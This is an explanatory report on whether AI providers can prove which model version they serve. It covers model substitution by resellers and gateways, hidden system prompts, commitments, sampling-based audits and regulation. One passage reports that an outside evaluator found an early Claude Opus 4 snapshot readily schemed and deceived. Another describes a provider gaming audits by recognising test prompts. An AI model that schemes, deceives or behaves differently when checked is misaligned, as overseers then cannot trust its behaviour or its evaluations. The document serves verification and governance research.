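# Proof of deployment: can an AI provider show which model version it is serving?

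## What would a provider have to prove?

A proof of deployment is evidence that a hosted AI model is the version its provider claims, in a form that someone other than the provider can check. Few people run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on their own machines. Instead, they send a question and the name of a model over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model and returns the answer as text. The provider may have developed the model or may only host it. A verifier is anyone who wants to check the provider's claim, such as the customer, an auditor, a regulator, or possibly another state. The verifier is concerned about model substitution, which occurs when an answer comes from a model or configuration other than the one claimed.

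### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a clinic's software asks a provider whether a patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen, and requests an answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta has released for anyone to download.

The software sends the question to a gateway, such as OpenRouter, which passes it on to one of several providers. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter by default spreads requests over the providers that host the named model, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider charging $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore nine times as likely to get the request first as one charging $3. If that provider fails, OpenRouter sends the request to another. Customers can also list back-up models, in which case a different model may answer after an outage, a rate limit or a moderation flag, according to OpenRouter's *Models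 & Routing*.

The chosen provider may then add a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the customer's text. The clinic's software probably has its own system prompt, but the clinic never sees one that the provider adds. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of models on OpenRouter, left out 25 models because every available provider injected hidden instructions. The token counts revealed these instructions, since a message consisting of "hi" should not come to dozens of tokens.

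A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, define it; Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Model names and checkpoints do not match one to one. Bruckner (2026) notes in *One Token Is Enough* that a gateway's catalogue may list the same checkpoint as a rolling "latest" alias, a dated snapshot and a free tier.

The provider also chooses how precisely to store the model's weights. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they fill 35. Reducing the number of bits, called quantization, saves memory and money but can make answers worse on some prompts. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, and the options include "unknown" as well as values from 4 bits to 32.

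The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A sampling rule then picks one token. The usual rule gives token *i*, with logit *l*ᵢ, a probability proportional to exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. When *T* is near zero, the top-scoring token is chosen almost every time; higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The provider's software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The clinic can request a temperature, but OpenRouter warns that by default a request may still go to a provider that does not support some of its settings, and that the provider will ignore any it does not recognise.

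A guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule that screens a model's inputs, outputs or actions. Here, one might block the question before the model receives it, or replace an answer that looks like unsafe medical advice. The clinic finally receives some text, a token count and a model name.

The served configuration is everything the provider uses to turn a request into an answer: weights, precision, hidden instructions, sampling settings, routing and safety filters. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a public model name as routing to a configuration that is put together when a request arrives. Providers update the parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

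### Why the name is not evidence

The response includes a model field, which OpenAI's *Chat streaming* documentation defines as a string, "The model used for the chat completion." Whoever sends the response fills in that string, so a provider that swapped the model could still enter the old name. Bruckner writes, "Nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model produced the answer."

More detailed labels have the same weakness. OpenAI's older interface returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, keeping the prompt, settings and account fixed. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated snapshot that OpenAI documents as a pinned version, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. No code accounted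 for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. A verifier learns little from a change in the code, because the change may come from the hardware or serving software rather than the weights, and OpenAI has not published the code's exact meaning. A constant code would not prove that the model stayed the same either, because the provider writes the code.

Asking the model is no better. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text before it, and its training data contains many examples of other assistants introducing themselves. In 2026, *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Wrong names appeared in about 8% of all answers, but in under 1% of the median model's answers. One Claude model, asked in Chinese which company had developed it, answered that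 it was Alibaba's Qwen. The gateway does not seem to have caused these errors by substituting another model, because the two Claude models compared across providers had matching error rates through Anthropic's own interface and through OpenRouter.

Indirect questions produce more errors. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the identity question inside stories, hypothetical situations and pictures. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Krishna and Jain also reached the models through OpenRouter, so their figures assume that the gateway served the models they requested. A genuine model can therefore give a wrong name, and a substitute can give the right one if a hidden system prompt supplies it.

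### Five claims

"We serve Llama 3.3 70B" could mean several things, and some are much harder to prove than others. In rising order of strength, a provider might claim that:

1. these weights produced this answer;
2. they did so at this numerical precision and with this sampling rule;
3. the model ran under these hidden instructions and no others;
4. these safety measures were running;
5. all of this holds for the provider's whole traffic.

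Each claim includes the ones above it. Precision is listed separately because whether a 4-bit copy still counts as "these weights" is partly a matter of definition. A provider could run the right checkpoint at full precision but add an instruction to keep medical answers short, which would give the clinic a different product. It could also leave the instructions unchanged but turn off the filter for dangerous drug advice. Answers to ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the change, because the filter would have let them through anyway. The provider could also satisfy every claim only for the one request that somebody checks.

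There is another way to state the goal, which drops the weights and looks only at behaviour. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define "service integrity" with a formula. Let *M*\* be the model the customer contracted for and *S* whatever actually serves the requests. Then for every request *x* in a given workload,

D(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *S*(*x*) and *M*\*(*x*) are the probability distributions over complete answers, D is a measure of distance that the contract specifies, and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. (A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens consumed.)

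The clinic may only need answers that follow the same distribution, since it would then be getting what it paid for. Bruckner argues that a provider able to match a model's distributions on arbitrary prompts is in effect running that model. That seems right for arbitrary prompts, but a verifier can test only some of them. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes its configuration and then tunes the new one to match the old on the probes it expects. An auditor who examined particular weights for rare, dangerous behaviour has reason to want proof that the provider is serving those weights, not just that its outputs match on the sampled prompts.

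### Who holds the weights

How hard the claims are to prove depends a good deal on whether the verifier can get a copy of the model.

When a third party hosts an open-weight model, as in the clinic's case, the customer or an auditor can also hold the weights. The verifier can then run a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the claimed model, and compare its answers with the host's. Suspicion falls on the host because it can save money by running the model at lower numerical precision, and audits have found hosted models whose outputs did not match those of the published weights.

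When a developer serves its own closed-weight model, only the developer holds the weights, sometimes along with a cloud company that offers the model under licence, as Microsoft's Azure does with OpenAI's models. An outside verifier therefore has no copy to run. Zhou and colleagues point out that statistical tests can then only compare the service with its own earlier answers. Such tests can detect a change but cannot establish which model is being served. Stronger evidence needs the provider's help. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers could deploy 20 alone, and none of those 20 was a cryptographic or hardware mechanism.

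In the remaining case, a regulator requires a particular version because someone evaluated or approved it. The developer and any company that hosts the model for it usually still have the weights. The auditor may have used the model only through a pre-release interface and may have nothing but a report. The provider would have to show that the system in service today is the same as the one in the report, because several legal duties make sense only if it is.

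*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) catalogues technical questions that regulators would need answered, and two of them define what a provider would have to prove. The first is how anyone can verify that the deployed model version is the one that was evaluated or audited. The second is how to verify that safety measures are in place at deployment. These are separate questions because a product such as ChatGPT combines several models with input and output filters, all of which change over its life. The paper also points out that a system may change more often than anyone audits it. Better cryptography would not solve this, because even a perfect proof would then identify a deployed version that nobody has examined.

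### Fixing the claim: hashes and commitments

The provider first has to specify which weights its claim is about. The standard tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one. In ordinary software, a hash is often enough to identify a file. An auditor of a router's firmware, for example, can hash the file and compare the result with the expected one.

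A developer with secret weights can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights or settings without revealing them. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give the usual construction:

*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

Here *m* is the material to fix, *r* is a random string that the provider keeps secret, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The commitment is binding, meaning the provider cannot later produce a different *m* that fits *c*. It is also hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*. The random string matters most for short material. Without it, a rival could guess the wording of a system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched *c*.

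A commitment covers only what went into it, so a hash of the weights does not cover filters or instructions. A 4-bit copy of a model also has a different hash from the 16-bit original, so the provider must commit to the file it actually serves or accept some rule for how far the served model may differ from the committed one. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to the full-precision model, and the auditor tolerates small numerical deviations. More importantly, the verifier of a hosted model has no access to the file, so a provider can publish a correct commitment to one model and answer from another. The provider must also show that the committed model produced the answer, for instance through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code it loaded.

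### Checking a sample

Any check can flag an honest provider (a false positive) or pass a substituted answer (a false negative). False positives are a practical problem because honest providers' settings also vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists undocumented differences in temperature, truncation of unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, all of which change a genuine model's outputs.

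Checking every answer is usually too expensive, so verifiers sample. Let *q* be the share of answers that the provider substitutes, and suppose the verifier checks *n* answers at random with a check that always recognises a substitution and never raises a false alarm. Each check misses with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one substitution is therefore

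1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the provider substitutes 1% of its answers, 299 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The same number of checks is enough whether the service gives a million answers or a billion, which makes spot checks attractive for large services.

If a check detects a substitution only with probability *d*, then *q* × *d* replaces *q*. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of detecting at least one substitution.

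| Share of answers substituted | Checks needed if each recognises every substitution | Checks needed if each recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Even a very weak check can expose large-scale cheating. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the bad answers, yet about 3,000 checks are enough. Rare cheating is harder to catch. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese et al., earlier reported the same problem with files on remote servers. Spot checks caught a server that had damaged 1% of a file but were impractical when it had damaged only a single block. A provider that substitutes one answer in 10,000 would pass the clinic's 299 checks about 97% of the time.

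False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic. If each check wrongly flags an honest answer with probability α, then *k* independent checks produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. At α = 1%, an honest provider who undergoes 299 checks has a 95% chance of at least one flag, the same as the cheater's chance of being caught in the example above. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) limits false alarms by keeping *k* × α at or below 0.10, which allows ten checks per session at α = 1%. The alternative is to count the flags and test whether there are more than false alarms alone would explain. If the false alarm rate is 1% and a cheating provider substitutes 1% of answers, telling it from an honest provider with a 5% error rate in each direction takes roughly 1,600 checks instead of 299. Longer answers do not reduce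 the number of checks needed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) counts separate requests rather than tokens because the tokens within one answer depend on each other.

These numbers hold only if the sample is random and the provider cannot tell a check from ordinary traffic. Guo and colleagues state that assumption explicitly. Bruckner considers a provider that recognises known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model, so that every check passes whatever *q* is. A similar problem can arise less deliberately when configurations differ by region, account tier or time of day, because a verifier who sends every check from one account samples only that account's traffic. Coverage is the share of a provider's real traffic to which a piece of evidence applies, and it may be small for 299 checks from a single paying account in one country.

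## How often does the served model differ from the named one?

Nobody has measured this for the whole market, but researchers have audited small groups of resellers, gateways and hosts. Some of these services seem to always serve the model they name, while a classifier attributed only 13% of one gateway's answers to the named model. The audits use the major developers' own services as the baseline, so they cannot show whether OpenAI or Google serves the models it names. Most of what outsiders know about those services comes from the developers.

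The reason for a mismatch affects what kind of proof would help. Requiring proof that a provider loaded the right weights would expose a reseller that swaps models, but not a bug that garbles the right model's output.

### Fraud

OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, so unofficial resellers provide it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). A shadow API sells access to a proprietary model through the reseller's own account and does not document where it sends the requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and Azure because they document where they send requests.

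Zhang and colleagues started with papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code for the addresses of these APIs and eventually found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

The audit covered three of these services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each endpoint, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends selected questions and finds the model in a reference set whose replies are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one on sale. Three more matched the right model, but the match was unusually weak.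 In tests on endpoints whose models were known, the tool flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average, too few for chance to explain the eleven mismatches.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns:

| Pattern | Model on sale | Price relative to the official one | Model the answers resembled |
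|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 7 times | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 | the same | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o-mini | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |

Paying more did not protect the customer. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

The fingerprints are better evidence that something was wrong than of which model was served instead. LLMmap picks the nearest match in its reference set, so it can misidentify a model outside the set. This seems to have happened in the GPT-5 example. At the two resellers whose "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the model had just nine billion weights. Zhang and colleagues notice the discrepancy and suggest that a substitute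 can perform comparably on standard tests. It seems more likely that the answers came from a stronger model missing from the reference set, or from GPT-5 with altered settings. A second statistical test found that the resellers' answers differed from those of the official GPT-5.

Six of the eleven mismatches pointed to a weaker model. The other five pointed to a larger, newer or differently dated model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so not all the mismatches look like attempts to save money. Zhang and colleagues say their label, "deceptive model claim", does not establish what the operator intended, and a reseller may have bought from a dishonest supplier.

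The 45.83% figure comes from tests of three resellers in late 2025. The other 14 services were not tested, and the figure does not cover customers who buy directly from OpenAI.

### Cost-saving

A provider can also serve the right model but limit how much computation it uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, so they were probably serving the right weights. But its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, was about 37% there, against 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's thinking budget, the number of tokens it can use for reasoning before it answers. The three scores were almost identical, so the resellers may also have shared a supplier.

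Gateways have a similar incentive, since they can charge for an expensive model and call a cheaper one. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked ten commercial gateways for this, partly masking their names. They asked 24 models 55 questions, 12 times each, through the developers' own services. They trained a classifier for each model on features of the answers, such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. They then asked the gateways the same questions five times each, which gave 275 answers per model.

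The classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers through OpenAI's own service. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised between 89% and 97% of answers as GPT-5's at five of them, 71% at a sixth, and 48%, 35% and 13% at the other three. If substitution explained the whole shortfall, and the classifier never mistook a substitute for GPT-5, the gateway with the lowest rate was answering about 87% of requests with another model. That is a high-end estimate, because a gateway that adds instructions or cuts text would also make genuine answers harder to recognise.

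Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a name and a preference. OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed every memory check in all five runs. The model that one gateway labeled "GPT-4o" passed the second-to-last check in only one of five runs and the last check in only two. Either a weaker model was answering or the gateway was dropping earlier turns, which would save tokens.

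Accurate billing did not mean that a gateway served the model it named. The gateway that scored 13% on GPT-5 billed GPT-4o correctly. Another charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, yet the classifier recognised 90% of its GPT-4o answers. Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of any of these practices in the gateways' public documentation, so a customer would have needed a comparison like theirs to notice them.

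### Error

An open-weight model can have dozens of hosts, each with its own software. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers listed on one platform in late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Services sold under the same model name differed in speed, maximum input length and error reporting. Li and colleagues, who work for a company that routes requests between providers, did not test whether the weights were the same.

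Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, started comparing hosts after users complained about tool calls. A tool call is a request that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as a database search, and it has to follow a fixed format. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and to its own service, then compares when each one makes a tool call. Precision *P* is the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made. Recall *R* is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the vendor also made. The score combines them as

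F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. These are some of the results for the September version of Kimi K2, tested on 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Tool calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service, repeated | 84% on average | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | at least 80% | 76.00% |
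| Together | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agree only about 84% of the time because sampling is random, so the company accepts anything above 80%. Ten of the 12 outside vendors passed. Nebius scored far below the threshold, making 644 tool calls compared with Moonshot's 1,274. For the reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, the threshold was 73%, and two of 11 vendors missed it, one of them with 72.22%.

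Much of this looks like careless engineering. Four vendors produced correctly formatted calls about 72% of the time, close to the scores of vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use to run models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran the published weights on vLLM, hoping to match Moonshot's results, and found the initial performance "broken". Moonshot advises vendors to update their software, enforce the output format and rename the labels on earlier tool calls, which Moonshot's own service does automatically. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with a 2026 model, traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

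Moonshot competes with these vendors to sell access to Kimi, and it treats its own service as correct by definition. Its test also cannot distinguish a quantized model from a badly configured one.

With closed weights, the public may learn of an error only when the developer admits to it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025.

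The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

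The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai characters.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. To pick the next token quickly, Anthropic used an approximate search for the highest-scoring candidates. Under some conditions the search returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The fault surfaced when Anthropic removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding it.

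Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began deploying a routing fix on 4 September and had it on all of its own platforms by 16 September. It rolled back the change behind the compiler problem on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Claude Opus 3.

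The share of requests that were misrouted depended on where the customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If a verifier had made 299 random checks and could recognise every misrouted answer, it would have had a 91% chance of catching the bug at the 0.8% rate, a 42% chance at Amazon's peak, and close to no chance on Google's service. Real checks would have done worse because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose first request reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so repeated checks in one session would not have been independent.

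Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot check this, and other developers may have had similar bugs that they did not disclose.

### Disclosed routing

Some services openly pass requests to another model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

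According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the apps show a notice when they switch models, label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and stay on the older model for the rest of the conversation. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. Software that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The API returns the refusal as a successful response with a code that gives the reason, so a program that ignores the code could mistake the refusal for an ordinary reply.

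Under one of the original safeguards, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without showing the user. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself instead of switching to another model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison quotes the description of this safeguard from the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic reports its tests and safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

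Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not the individual cases. After an outcry it apologised, and two days after the launch it revised the system card so that these requests would visibly fall back to an Opus model too. Without the disclosure, an outsider would have had little chance of finding out. With 0.03% of traffic affected, they would need almost 10,000 random checks for a 95% chance of hitting at least one affected request. They could improve the odds by asking about the restricted subjects, but would then have to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

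### Silent updates

Silent updates are the hardest cause to count. Ristea and Mavroudis collected configuration codes from OpenAI that kept changing under a fixed model name. Something behind the name was therefore changing, but the codes don't show whether it was the weights. Anthropic's bugs are better documented. In late August 2025, the company rewrote the code that picks each token without changing its model names, and customers learned of this from the September postmortem.

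One model name can cover several configurations, even when the provider announces its updates. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 answered the biology questions that Fable 5's classifiers caught. Anthropic later switched those questions to Opus 5. It also updated the biology classifier on its own platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until they did, the same question to the same named model could go through a different version of the classifier on those clouds than on Anthropic's platform.

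### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an unreleased "experimental chat version". Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers took the ranking to describe the model they could download. Users then noticed that the leaderboard version wrote longer, chattier answers than the released one and filled them with emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. People could compare the two versions because Meta had published the weights.

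Safety evaluators, too, can test a different version from the one released. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because of how readily it schemed and deceived. Anthropic released a later snapshot and said it had largely dealt with the problem. Apollo's warning therefore applied to a snapshot that the public never used, which outsiders know because Anthropic reported it.

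Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the evaluations used the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. If one takes Anthropic's word, this establishes which weights it tested, but a result can also depend on the rest of the configuration. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners and without some of the safeguards. On tests of writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model.

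## Which rules and audits depend on the deployed version?

Several laws require AI developers to test a model and report the results. These reports are useful only if the public gets the model that was tested, or one similar enough that the results still apply. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by requiring developers to report again after a significant change. None of the laws discussed here requires a provider to prove by technical means which version it is serving.

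### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the AI systems that companies build with them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A code of practice describes the duties in more detail. It is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

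The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A provider that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must list the versions on offer, explain how their safeguards differ and include the system prompt.

The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation per answer, and a serious incident. Before releasing a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the new assessment. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Each update carries a version number, a date and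 a list of changes.

These triggers cover more than the Act's own threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the threshold counts only training computation and ignores what happens when the model runs. But the triggers depend on the provider's judgement of its own risks, so an outsider who sees no update cannot tell whether nothing changed or the provider thought the change unimportant.

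The code's transparency chapter contains the nearest thing to a technical identifier. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes the weights, or the service's web address if it does not. Anyone who downloads the weights can check the hash. The web address is much less useful because it identifies the service but not the model running behind it.

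The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself only if the information it requested was insufficient or its scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then lets it demand access that includes the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

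The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its visits. This helps with version checks, because a provider that cannot recognise the inspector's requests will find it harder to send them to a special model. An inspector with access to the servers could hash the files there and compare them with the tested checkpoint, but the regulation's access rules do not require that comparison or oblige the provider to keep a hash for it.

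The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incorrect information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.

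The statute does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report, so in effect each company sets its own threshold. The law penalises large developers that break their own frameworks or make misleading statements about following them, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The report must give a release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, but it does not have to include a hash or other technical identifier.

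New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Like California's law, the act does not require technical proof of which version a provider is serving.

Developers may be able to use one document to comply with several of these regimes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53 and includes a section on updating model reports.

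Both state laws apply to companies that train models. Most of the resellers and gateways where audits found the worst mismatches don't train models, and neither do many hosts of open-weight models. Such a host doesn't have to report to either state if it quietly serves a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B.

### Consumer law

Consumer law covers resellers and hosts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, without having to show that the seller meant to deceive. A reseller that sold a small open-weight model as GPT-5 would clearly be making such a claim.

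Disclosed substitutions are harder to judge. *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports the view that a provider could still be deceiving customers if it buried the disclosure in its documentation and chose a default that worked against them. It also reports that American law usually treats access to a model as a service rather than a good, which makes ordinary product warranties hard to apply. The wording of the contract then matters more.

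Consumer law has no reporting trigger, because the duty applies to every claim a seller makes, but it does sometimes require evidence. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. EU law goes further for consumers who buy a continuous digital service. If a fault appears during the contract, the trader has to prove that the service was as promised. Neither regime specifies what kind of evidence is enough, and a provider would probably start with its own deployment records. The EU rule doesn't cover the clinic from the earlier example, because the clinic is a business.

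The version can also matter in court. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer's output by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. 商傳媒 describes a lawyer who cannot say which model, version or precision produced a passage because the AI tool routes requests among models. Legal and industry experts want each answer to carry a hardware-signed statement with the model's identifier, its precision, and hashes of its weights and system prompt. The American rule does not require such a statement, and a court might accept testimony from the provider's engineers.

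### When does a change make a different system?

All these rules need a way to test whether two systems are the same. A regulator could keep a registry of model versions, but Reuel and colleagues treat what it should store and how anyone could verify the entries as open questions. The problem is partly technical, but someone also has to decide what should count as the same system.

A hash of the weights is the strictest test of whether two models are the same. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are much looser. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so dozens of checkpoints can legally be one model. When another company modifies the model, the guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation.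 Quantization takes almost no computation, so it falls well below that threshold.

The table compares the hash test with the reporting rules for four common changes. The last two columns are interpretations of the texts, not settled law.

| Change | Hash of the weights | EU safety code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Different | Update the report if capabilities or tendencies change materially | New report if the change is substantial by the developer's own criteria |
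| 4-bit copy of the model | Different | Probably no update unless tests show a material change | Probably no new report |
| New hidden instructions | Same | Update if behaviour changes materially | Unclear, because the weights are the same |
| Weaker safety filter | Same | Update if the case for acceptable risk relied on the filter | Unclear, for the same reason |

The hash of the weights is a poor guide to which changes matter. It changes for a 4-bit copy that may behave almost identically, but stays the same when a filter is weakened, which could be the most dangerous change of the four. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have the same hash because they differ only in their safeguards. A useful registry entry would therefore need hashes of the instructions and filters as well as the weights, along with the precision and the test results for that combination.

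Small changes also add up. Suppose a rule requires a new report when a model's rate of dangerous answers rises by 20%, and each update raises the rate by 10%. If the provider compares each version with the one before, no update triggers a report, but after ten updates the rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the second update triggers a report, since 1.1² = 1.21. The EU code's six-monthly updates limit this drift for the most capable models. SB 53 has no equivalent for its transparency reports, and a developer's framework could use either comparison.

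### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already faces this problem with medical software that manufacturers retrain after it goes on sale. Normally a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress added another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

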